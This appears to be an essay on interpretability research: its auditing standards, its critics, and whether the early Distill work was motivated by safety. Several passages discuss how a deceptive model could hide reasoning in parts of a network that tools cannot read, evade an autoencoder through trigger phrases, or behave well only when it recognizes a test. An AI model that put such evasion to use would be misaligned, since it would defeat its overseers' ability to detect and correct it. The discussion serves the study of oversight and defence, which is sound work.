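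Equal accuracy is a weaker standard than it sounds, because two classifiers that are each right about 70 percent of photographs can disagree about 60 percent of them if they never get the same photograph wrong. A translation could even score higher by leaving out a flaw in the network. In the auditing game, the altered network labels photographs containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Readable code without this rule would be slightly more accurate than the network, and an auditor who read it would find nothing wrong. Comparing the answers photograph by photograph would be a better test, though it would still miss differences on inputs that nobody tried.

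In the 2023 talk, Olah said that "the weights are the code" and that feature visualizations are suggestive variable names. He didn't mean translating networks into a language like Python. A car detector responds to windows above wheels, and he thought there was no simpler explanation of it than the weights connecting it to the window and wheel detectors. The work is to find out what each part represents. His best example was InceptionV1's curve detectors, which he said researchers had understood well enough to rewrite the whole circuit from scratch.

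Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less impressed by the curve-detector work. In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), he estimated that it explained about half of the relevant loss. Because the last improvements in a model take most of the training, he thought this was probably less than 10 percent of what training had produced in the curve detectors.

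Greenblatt's own standard for ambitious success was that researchers should be able to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model, well enough to build an AI that performs as well as the original would have if trained with 90 percent of the compute. For a model with a trillion parameters, he expected the explanations to total at least 100 million words. Reading them once at 250 words a minute would take more than three years of full-time work, so even a faithful and readable translation might be too long for any one person to check.

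### Where a deceptive model could hide

Pace (2019) made the main security objection in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post that grew out of the comments. He imagined a prison where the staff have prisoners do maintenance work. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work and punish plotting there, so the prisoners will do more useful work in block 17 and dig their tunnel in block 18.

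The unwatched rooms stand for the parts of a network that developers can't interpret, since they can already look at every weight. Pace worried that better tools would help developers get useful work out of a model, while any reasoning directed against the developers moved somewhere the tools couldn't reach. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in his summary of the post that using the tools during training could have the same effect even without a cunning model, much as the Building Blocks team had warned.

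By 2025, Neel Nanda hoped for much less than full transparency. Introducing an interview with him that July, Wiblin wrote that picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time should help people "muddle through", as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

How much partial interpretability helps depends on which concepts the tools cannot read. Suppose they can read 90 percent of a model's concepts, and the model considers sabotage on five occasions. If sabotage is a readable concept and the tools have an independent 90 percent chance of detecting it each time, they will almost certainly catch it at least once, but they will never catch it if it is among the unreadable 10 percent. The chance of missing an accidental flaw is therefore roughly one in ten, but it could be close to 100 percent for sabotage if training has pushed the model towards the unreadable concepts.

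Shah replied to Pace that developers should avoid creating a powerful adversary. They could build systems that try to do what people want, limit how powerful the systems become, or not build them at all. Securing a hostile and much more capable system should be the last resort. Under this plan, developers would use interpretability tools to look for adversarial reasoning before it becomes powerful. The tools would still need a very low failure rate, but no powerful adversary would be working against them yet.

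Shah added that this relied on AI improving gradually, and that he would be much less optimistic otherwise. Another commenter objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned about AGI, didn't expect powerful adversaries to be easy to avoid and would want a method that works even if someone creates one by accident. Shah's reply seems strong for tools that developers use throughout training, but weaker for auditing a finished model that is already very capable.

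In his 2023 critique, Segerie called auditing for deception "out of reach". One of his arguments, taken from Hubinger, is that a deceptive model may not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may not yet have a plan for an auditor to find, just as a factory-cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. The model might still seize power if the opportunity came.

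Segerie also thought it made little sense to ask whether a single feature is dangerous. A gun detector might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognizes dangerous objects, and a model can represent the concept of lying without producing lies.

This is a problem for what Olah described earlier that year as his most ambitious hope for safety. He wanted researchers to be able to say that a model would never deliberately do a particular thing in any situation, because it had no features that would take part in doing it. He called the idea "kind of crazy" and said nobody was close to it. He also expected it to involve claims about circuits, which partly answers the point about guns, because a circuit shows how the model uses the gun detector. Ruling out a plan that the model could later put together from harmless parts would be harder.

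A case from 2025 shows that much less ambitious tools can help with a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's interpretability team computed

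v = a_test − a_real

where a_test is the model's activation vector for a prompt such as "you're in a test", and a_real is the vector for one such as "you are talking to a real user". They subtracted v from the model's activations while it took the tests. This made it less aware that they were tests, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

This is good evidence that partial access to a model's internals can be useful when the model's answers are no longer informative. It is a weak test of Pace's objection, because nothing suggests that Sonnet had learned to hide its suspicions from this kind of tool.

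Segerie later reviewed his critique and decided that "out of reach" had been slightly too strong. He still thought that auditing deception was much simpler without interpretability, and that work on models' behaviour had produced the first major audits. He also gave an example of how a sparse autoencoder could miss a hidden behaviour. If a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase, and that phrase never appears in the autoencoder's training data, the autoencoder's dictionary may contain no entry for the deception.

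### Whether understanding speeds up AI

Olah had accepted that interpretability might speed up AI development, but expected the benefits for safety to be larger and to come sooner. Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, worried that opaque methods might never produce general intelligence, but that moderately well-understood designs might do so without being reliable enough to align.

Hubinger replied under his post that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods probably could too. He thought there were many ways to build AGI, and that interpretability could make available some that were easier to align. If one of these also turned out to be the quickest, even developers who didn't care about safety would take a safer approach.

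Shah didn't think this argument was clever enough to need special suspicion, since engineers generally build things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work. Shah thought Arnold's middle ground was possible but required more assumptions. It would also mean that the field reached capable but unsafe designs before safe ones, which would make alignment look hopeless with or without interpretability work. Arnold still thought there was a moderate chance that a little understanding was more dangerous than none.

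Steven Byrnes suggested distinguishing between understanding the weights and activations of one trained model and understanding why a certain architecture and training method suit a task. He thought understanding the trained model was great for safety, while understanding the design did a lot for capabilities but little for safety. He expected the field to learn about design anyway, so he saw the Clarity team's contribution as making it a priority to understand trained models.

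Olah replied that many people expect understanding a model to lead to better designs. Most experiments give a researcher only one or two bits of information about whether the loss went up or down, and looking inside the model might give far more. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place. To make a network better at judging 3D shapes, a researcher could try adding neurons there.

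While Olah's team spent a lot of time reaching this conclusion, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got a much better network.

Olah had also interviewed machine learning researchers at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all wanted it to suggest ways of improving their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow much faster once it could do this, but would then also advance capabilities. This complicates his hope of changing the field, because the results most likely to win people over are the ones that safety researchers had reason to worry about.

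There has been some acceleration of this kind, though it seems to have been modest. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models (an alternative to the usual design of language models), such as H3. Segerie had warned in 2023 that interpretability would be too dangerous to publish once it became useful. In his later review, he thought he had been wrong, because interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities so far, though he wouldn't be very surprised if it led to a new kind of model that learns from much less data.

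Trial and error with more computing power has remained hard to beat, so interpretability has had little effect on how developers design models. This is probably why the fear and the hope have both mostly not come true.

### Whether other methods would do better

Segerie's broadest claim was that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. He argued that interpretability researchers mostly explain things that others have already noticed. For example, people first observed grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to generalize long after memorizing its training examples, and only then looked inside the network to explain it. He preferred prompting models to reveal bad behaviour, attacking them with adversarial inputs, monitoring the reasoning they write out, and working on policy. He also thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

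Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, strongly disagreed with this way of judging basic research. He wrote that before anyone knew what electricity was, nobody could have described its useful applications. Abram Demski thought much of the critique amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, which researchers could fix by doing better work. Shah, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, hoped that interpretability would give other safety methods new things to build on. For instance, it might identify the considerations a model's answer depends on, so that testers could design situations that change those considerations.

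*Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that a critique this broad has to show that interpretability wouldn't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of plausible futures, and that describing some futures where it fails isn't enough. The alternatives to interpretability also have gaps. *Transparency and AGI safety* notes that adversarial training isn't guaranteed to find every failure in advance, and that formal verification requires a description of all possible inputs, which seems hard to provide for a very general system.

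In his review, Segerie conceded that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he had undervalued scientific understanding. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that outperformed ordinary methods at a practical goal, outside toy problems. The later Sonnet 4.5 audit might be an exception, though subtracting one activation vector from another requires almost no knowledge of the model's mechanisms.

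Hendrycks and Hiscott went further and argued that the mechanistic approach starts from the wrong assumption. They see large models as complex systems whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. They doubted that anyone could reduce an advanced model's terabytes of weights to a paragraph that a person can grasp. If that were possible, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a big model. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

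This is a strong argument against short explanations, but Olah never promised a short explanation. Reducing a terabyte model to a kilobyte means compressing it by a factor of a billion. Greenblatt's 200,000 pages assume a factor of at most about 1,000, and Olah had spoken of code as long as the Linux kernel. However, people would again have to rely on AI systems to read explanations this long.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and uses them to strengthen or suppress traits such as honesty. Their point about unusual cases applies to this approach too, because one pattern for honesty is a very compressed description of when a model lies. Its advantage is practical, since developers can change the pattern and immediately see whether the model behaves differently.

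### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in a similar direction during 2025, partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders, and explained the change publicly around the start of December. In the first half of 2024, the team had mostly tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much from this, because nobody knew what greater accuracy would let them do.

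The team learned more when it tried to apply the dictionaries. They were quite useful for finding explanations that a researcher hadn't thought of. But if the researcher already knew which concept to detect or change, simpler tools such as probes worked better. The team had also expected classifiers built from a few dictionary entries to work better on unfamiliar data, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that they mostly did not.

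The team now starts from a long-term aim, such as stopping future models from noticing that they are being tested, and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task to check whether they have found anything true and useful. The team didn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with enough time.

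*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding models. It compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. It also argues that understanding should be more durable, because AGI will probably differ a lot from current models, and a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

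The post's best evidence of progress is that explanations are getting simpler. In 2022, a well-known account of one simple behaviour in a language model involved over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total. OpenAI's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, though it does so in models it trains specially to have few connections. According to the post, the method should extend to existing models, but this remains a guess. The post also concedes that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding researchers have come up with.

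One commenter liked most of this research but doubted that its goal was attainable, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even answering one question with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer. If the goal was only better-supported answers, the commenter didn't see how it differed from pragmatic interpretability.

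Another commenter thought pragmatic methods could ultimately achieve less than a deeper understanding of models, because developers who find a useful signal tend to optimize against it, which encourages models to obscure it. With a deeper understanding, developers might be able to correct the cause of the problem instead. Pace had raised much the same concern in 2019 to question the value of partial transparency, whereas this commenter used it as a reason to aim for complete transparency.

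In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the field's history as early success on very small language models, followed by a return in 2024 and 2025 to feeling "confused and miserable". Researchers still disagreed about how to measure progress. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field mainly lacks good evaluation criteria. They propose judging a finding by whether it helps people make concrete decisions outside interpretability research.

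*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) warns that measures like this crowd out understanding. Interpretability takes the extra work of examining a model's internals, but researchers compare it with methods that skip this work, and only the research that wins the comparison survives. The post applies this criticism to Anthropic's method for describing activations in ordinary sentences. Researchers can't trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the descriptions may make things up.

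Much of this disagreement depends on which tasks researchers choose. If the right prompt can elicit a model's bad behaviour, tools that use only its answers have a natural advantage, and they did best in the AuditBench comparison. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, by contrast, running more tests that the model could recognize would probably have kept giving reassuring results. Researchers could keep Orgad and colleagues' practical standard and still include many more cases like that audit.

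## Was it safety research or basic science?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now judges its work largely by whether it helps with tasks that matter for safety. Holding the Distill-era work to that standard would be a little unfair if its researchers never meant it as safety research. Their stated reasons for doing the work varied with the year, the writer and where it was published.

### The reasons they gave at the time

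| Text | Published by | Reasons given | Safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mordvintsev and colleagues, June 2015 | Google | Understanding how networks classify, improving their design, checking what they learned, making art | None |
| *Feature Visualization*, November 2017 | Distill | A general need for people to be able to interpret networks | None |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, March 2018 | Distill | Confidence in models, detecting bias, curiosity | Yes, towards the end |
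| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, the announcement, March 2018 | Google | Finding out how networks do what they do | None |
| *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, March 2019 | Distill | Finding out what networks have learned, confidence in models, better experiments, creative tools | None |
| *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the announcement, March 2019 | Google | Showing what networks "see", making machine learning accessible and interpretable | None |
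| OpenAI, March 2019 | OpenAI | Auditing, finding weaknesses, safety when the stakes are high | Yes, as a main reason |

The "None" for 2015 depends on a narrow meaning of safety. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka wanted to check whether a network had learned the right features, and their finding that it pictured dumbbells with arms attached was an early example of what Olah later called auditing. But they treated the arms as a training mishap and didn't mention any harm that might follow. They also wondered whether networks could help explain the roots of creativity. Two weeks later, when they released their code in *DeepDream - a code example for visualizing Neural Networks*, they mentioned insight into networks and "beautiful art" in the same sentence.

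The 2017 article is the vaguest about its motivation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that the field had formed in response to "these concerns", but the only concern they described was a growing sense that networks need to be interpretable. This could mean safety, fairness or plain scientific frustration. The acknowledgments are weak evidence of motive, because the 17 people thanked for comments, thoughts and support include Dario Amodei but also Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Been Kim, who was about to publish criticism of heatmaps.

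The safety argument did not grow from one Distill article to the next. The 2018 article has an explicit proposal for training safer models, but the 2019 article has nothing comparable, even though its results on misleading patches would have suited a safety argument better.

### Two announcements on one day

Google and OpenAI both announced activation atlases on 6 March 2019. Shan Carter wrote Google's post, and Olah and Schubert wrote OpenAI's.

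Carter began with how widely people use neural networks, from tagging photographs to driving cars, and wrote that how a network does its task "can sometimes remain a bit of a mystery". Most of the post describes the pictures. Carter showed how a vague "mammalian" area in one layer separates into animals and people in the next, and how sand and water, which are distinct in a middle layer, seem to fuse into a single activation in a later one. Near the end, Carter described the baseball example as a shortcut used by "this research model". Carter then offered the atlases as one more tool for making machine learning accessible and interpretable, along with notebooks that readers could run in a browser.

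Olah and Schubert wrote that understanding networks "isn't solely a question of scientific curiosity". They compared neural networks with critical software, where engineers can review every path through the code or even prove that it meets a specification before anyone relies on it. Engineers had much less ability to review a neural network. Olah and Schubert wrote that without understanding networks, people would struggle to audit them and make sure they are safe when the stakes are high. They also called the collaboration with Google "safety-relevant research".

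Carter's post gives the most attention to the baseball flaw, which is funny and unlikely to matter in practice, while Olah and Schubert's gives the most to the noodles and connects them to bias.

The companies coordinated the release, and OpenAI's post thanks someone at Google for helping with it, so the difference probably didn't arise because the posts were written in isolation. But its cause is hard to tell, because the writers, their employers and their readers all differed. OpenAI's post also ends by inviting readers to apply for a job, so Olah and Schubert had a reason to describe the work in a way that would attract the people they wanted to hire.

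The joint article differs from both announcements. One main theme of its conclusion is that looking inside a model can build confidence in it, reveal where it isn't doing what people want, and give researchers more information than whether an error figure rose or fell. The other, which gets more space, is new tools. Carter, Olah and their co-authors imagined a painter dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. They also imagined searching a large collection for a kind of image that is hard to describe in words, or using an atlas to summarize an unfamiliar dataset.

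These ideas look like interface design, and the team presented them that way in March 2019. But the team also wrote that people might use a model's internal representations directly instead of leaving the model to automate a task. Eight months later, Olah's case for AGI safety included much the same idea under the name microscope AI. Whether a passage like this counts as safety research therefore depends partly on whether someone reads it before or after that later argument appeared.

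### What Olah wrote about his own motives

Olah was interested in the insides of neural networks before any of these texts appeared. In a November 2019 comment on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, he wrote that he had been obsessed with the question for almost seven years. His interest therefore began around the end of 2012 or in 2013, more than two years before DeepDream and about three years before he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

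*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* shows that Olah took the subject seriously by June 2016. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative, and that researchers needed to ground it in real machine learning. He described the paper's five problems with examples such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is quicker than going around it. He didn't mention interpretability, although he had been working on it for years and the post would have been an obvious place to discuss it.

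*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* contains a small piece of evidence for a safety motivation. Its one line on transparency has four references, two of them to Olah's own work, the essay *Visualizing Representations* and the 2015 post on DeepDream. So by mid-2016, 17 months before *Feature Visualization*, he and his co-authors saw his visualization work as at least related to safety, and they considered such related topics urgent and promising.

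Olah's most direct statement about motives came in the same 2019 discussion. After defending his optimism to Ben Pace, he admitted that he was "probably more motivated by aesthetics than optimism". He found beauty in the partial answers that turned up each year. He thought this was normal for a young research direction, and mentioned Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, a classic book on how sciences change.

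In this remark, Olah was comparing beauty with the expectation that the research would succeed, and he wasn't ranking beauty above safety. Someone who cares a great deal about AI risk can stick with one of several ways of reducing it because it is beautiful. Still, when Olah described what kept him going, he talked about the question itself, even though he had just spent a long exchange with Evan Hubinger explaining how interpretability might help with AGI.

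Olah sounded much the same two years later, after he had moved to Anthropic, and the safety argument had clearly not replaced his curiosity. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared networks to an alien organism that lands on Earth and can do remarkable things. He thought everybody would rush to find out how it worked, and that we should ask the same question about networks. In the companion interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he described Distill as an attempt to reduce research debt and said adults came round to his unusual path once he had $100,000 to work independently.

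Olah's colleagues didn't necessarily share his motives, and two of them, Mordvintsev and Carter, did much of the work. Olah had warned that not everyone around Distill would share his views on safety, though he didn't name anyone.

### How later histories describe it

Later writers knew where the work led, which can make an early motive look clearer than it was. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) examine how researchers came to use the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah coined it and first used it publicly in the circuits articles that began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he has confirmed more than once that he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which were losing credibility after tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues. The distinction was between scientific methods and had no particular connection to safety.

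The term later came to describe a community as well as a method. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe people who joined from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether, often because they thought language models posed an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. From 2021, a training programme for alignment researchers became a major route into the community. Until mid-2023, these newcomers mostly shared their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in the alignment community argued against publishing because the findings might help others build dangerous systems, a worry that makes most sense for people doing the research for the sake of safety.

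This history is good evidence that a large safety-driven community formed after the Distill years. It is weaker evidence about the small group that came before, because Saphra and Wiegreffe were mainly explaining a split among people who study language models. They also wrote that social responsibility, curiosity and the wish for better tools motivate researchers on both sides. Olah publicly argued for activation atlases on safety grounds in March 2019, a year before the circuits articles began, so at least one safety motive predated the community.

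*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a different account, in which the goal of AI safety united the mechanistic researchers and the older community in language processing. This seems wrong for the older community, at least in its early years. Many of its members studied whether networks learn grammar, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace that research back to 2016 without finding a safety motive behind it.

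*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a longer history, starting in 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied what certain kinds of network could and couldn't compute. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman used a statistical method to simplify a small network's internal activity and track how that activity changed as the network processed a sentence. In 2014, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published pictures of what AlexNet's detectors had learned. The survey reports that safety motivates many studies in the field, but the examples it cites are from 2023 and 2024. People had been looking inside networks for decades because they wanted to know what was there, so the Distill work didn't need a safety motive to begin.

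### Three ways to read the evidence

Safety may have been a motive from the start that the researchers left out of their published work. The best evidence for this is from 2016 onwards: the references in *Concrete Problems*, the 2018 article's thanks for conversations about safety, and Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding the Distill prize. Hubinger also wrote in 2019 that Olah had many thoughts on how interpretability could help with AGI safety, and that nobody had really recorded them before. This suggests that Olah had thought more about safety than he had published.

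But it is too strong to say that safety was a motive "from the start". There is no sign of it in 2012 or 2013, when Olah's interest began, or in the experiments Mordvintsev did outside his official duties in 2015. The silence about safety also needs an explanation. Olah can't have thought the subject was off limits on Google's blog, because he had published a post about it there in 2016.

How strongly silence about safety counts against a safety motive depends on how often a writer with that motive would mention it. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a writer has the motive. If a writer with the motive would mention it in 30 percent of announcements, and one without it never would, then one silent announcement lowers that probability to 41 percent. Three would lower it to 26 percent if the writer decided independently each time. In practice, a writer who leaves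 safety out of one announcement as a distraction will probably do the same in the next, so three silent announcements are weaker evidence than that.

Mentions of safety can be weak evidence too. Suppose OpenAI's researchers would mention safety 90 percent of the time if it motivated them and 60 percent of the time if it didn't, because their employer and readers cared about it. If we initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that safety motivated them, a mention would raise that only to 60 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why the OpenAI announcement can't settle the question by itself.

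The researchers may also have done the work for other reasons and added the safety justification later. The dates broadly support this. There was no safety argument in 2015 or 2017, a short one in 2018, a prominent one from OpenAI in 2019, and a full strategy that November. The work changed in a similar way. In 2017 the team put most of its technical effort into making images clearer and more varied. In 2019 it tested whether atlases reveal faults, and the Clarity team began measuring its progress with the auditing game. But researchers need clear images before they can use them for auditing, so the order doesn't prove that the aim changed.

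The safety justification could be sincere even if it came late. Olah needed about two years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool, and he may well have needed longer to see what it could do for safety. But this reading treats the group as one person who changed their mind, which doesn't fit the 2019 Distill article.

The third possibility is that motives and emphasis varied with the writer and the audience. The clearest evidence is the Distill article and Google's announcement of it, both written by Olah and Satyanarayan and published on 6 March 2018. In the article they discussed oversight and alignment, while on Google's blog they described one of deep learning's most exciting questions and looked forward to "deeper human understanding". Their beliefs can't have changed between the two texts, so the audience must explain most of the difference. The 2019 announcements are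 consistent with this but are weaker evidence, because too many things differed at once.

This explains the published record best, because the same people could leave safety out of one text and put it into another on the same day, but it doesn't show what each person privately cared about. Olah most plausibly started out of curiosity, was also motivated by safety by 2016, and by 2018 had begun to let safety affect what he proposed to do with the tools. The published evidence suggests that Carter was mostly interested in explanation and in tools that extend what people can do, and Mordvintsev in experiment and art. This evidence is thin, and either of them could have had safety concerns that they never wrote down.

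### Why people did the work, and whether it helps

Whether interpretability makes AI safer is a separate question from why people worked on it. A picture of a baseball can make InceptionV1 misclassify a whale as a shark, regardless of what Carter hoped to learn from the atlas. Zimmermann and colleagues found that feature visualizations did no better than photographs in their test, and that result would be just as discouraging if concern about AGI had motivated every researcher involved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also separates the two questions. It accepts that safety motivates much of the field, but says it is unclear whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most.

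Motives can still affect what researchers choose to show. Someone who wants to find out what is possible will look for the most striking examples, and the Distill teams were open about doing this. *Feature Visualization* showed random directions that were "hand-picked for interpretability", and the atlas team wrote that it had cherry-picked some comparisons for brevity. An auditor also needs to know how often a method works on neurons that nobody would choose for a figure. In 2017 nobody knew how much this selection mattered, but Borowski and colleagues later found only a small difference between hand-picked and random channels, so it may not have misled readers much about InceptionV1.

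Motives also affect who continues the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that if the alignment community lost faith in interpretability, some researchers and funding would leave, while other researchers would carry on out of curiosity. Olah's first three years or so were mostly false starts, and a funder who cared only about reducing risk would have had little reason to pay for a fourth. Olah had a reason to continue before there was much evidence that the work would succeed, because he found the answers beautiful, but that gave a funder no reason to expect the results to make AI safer.
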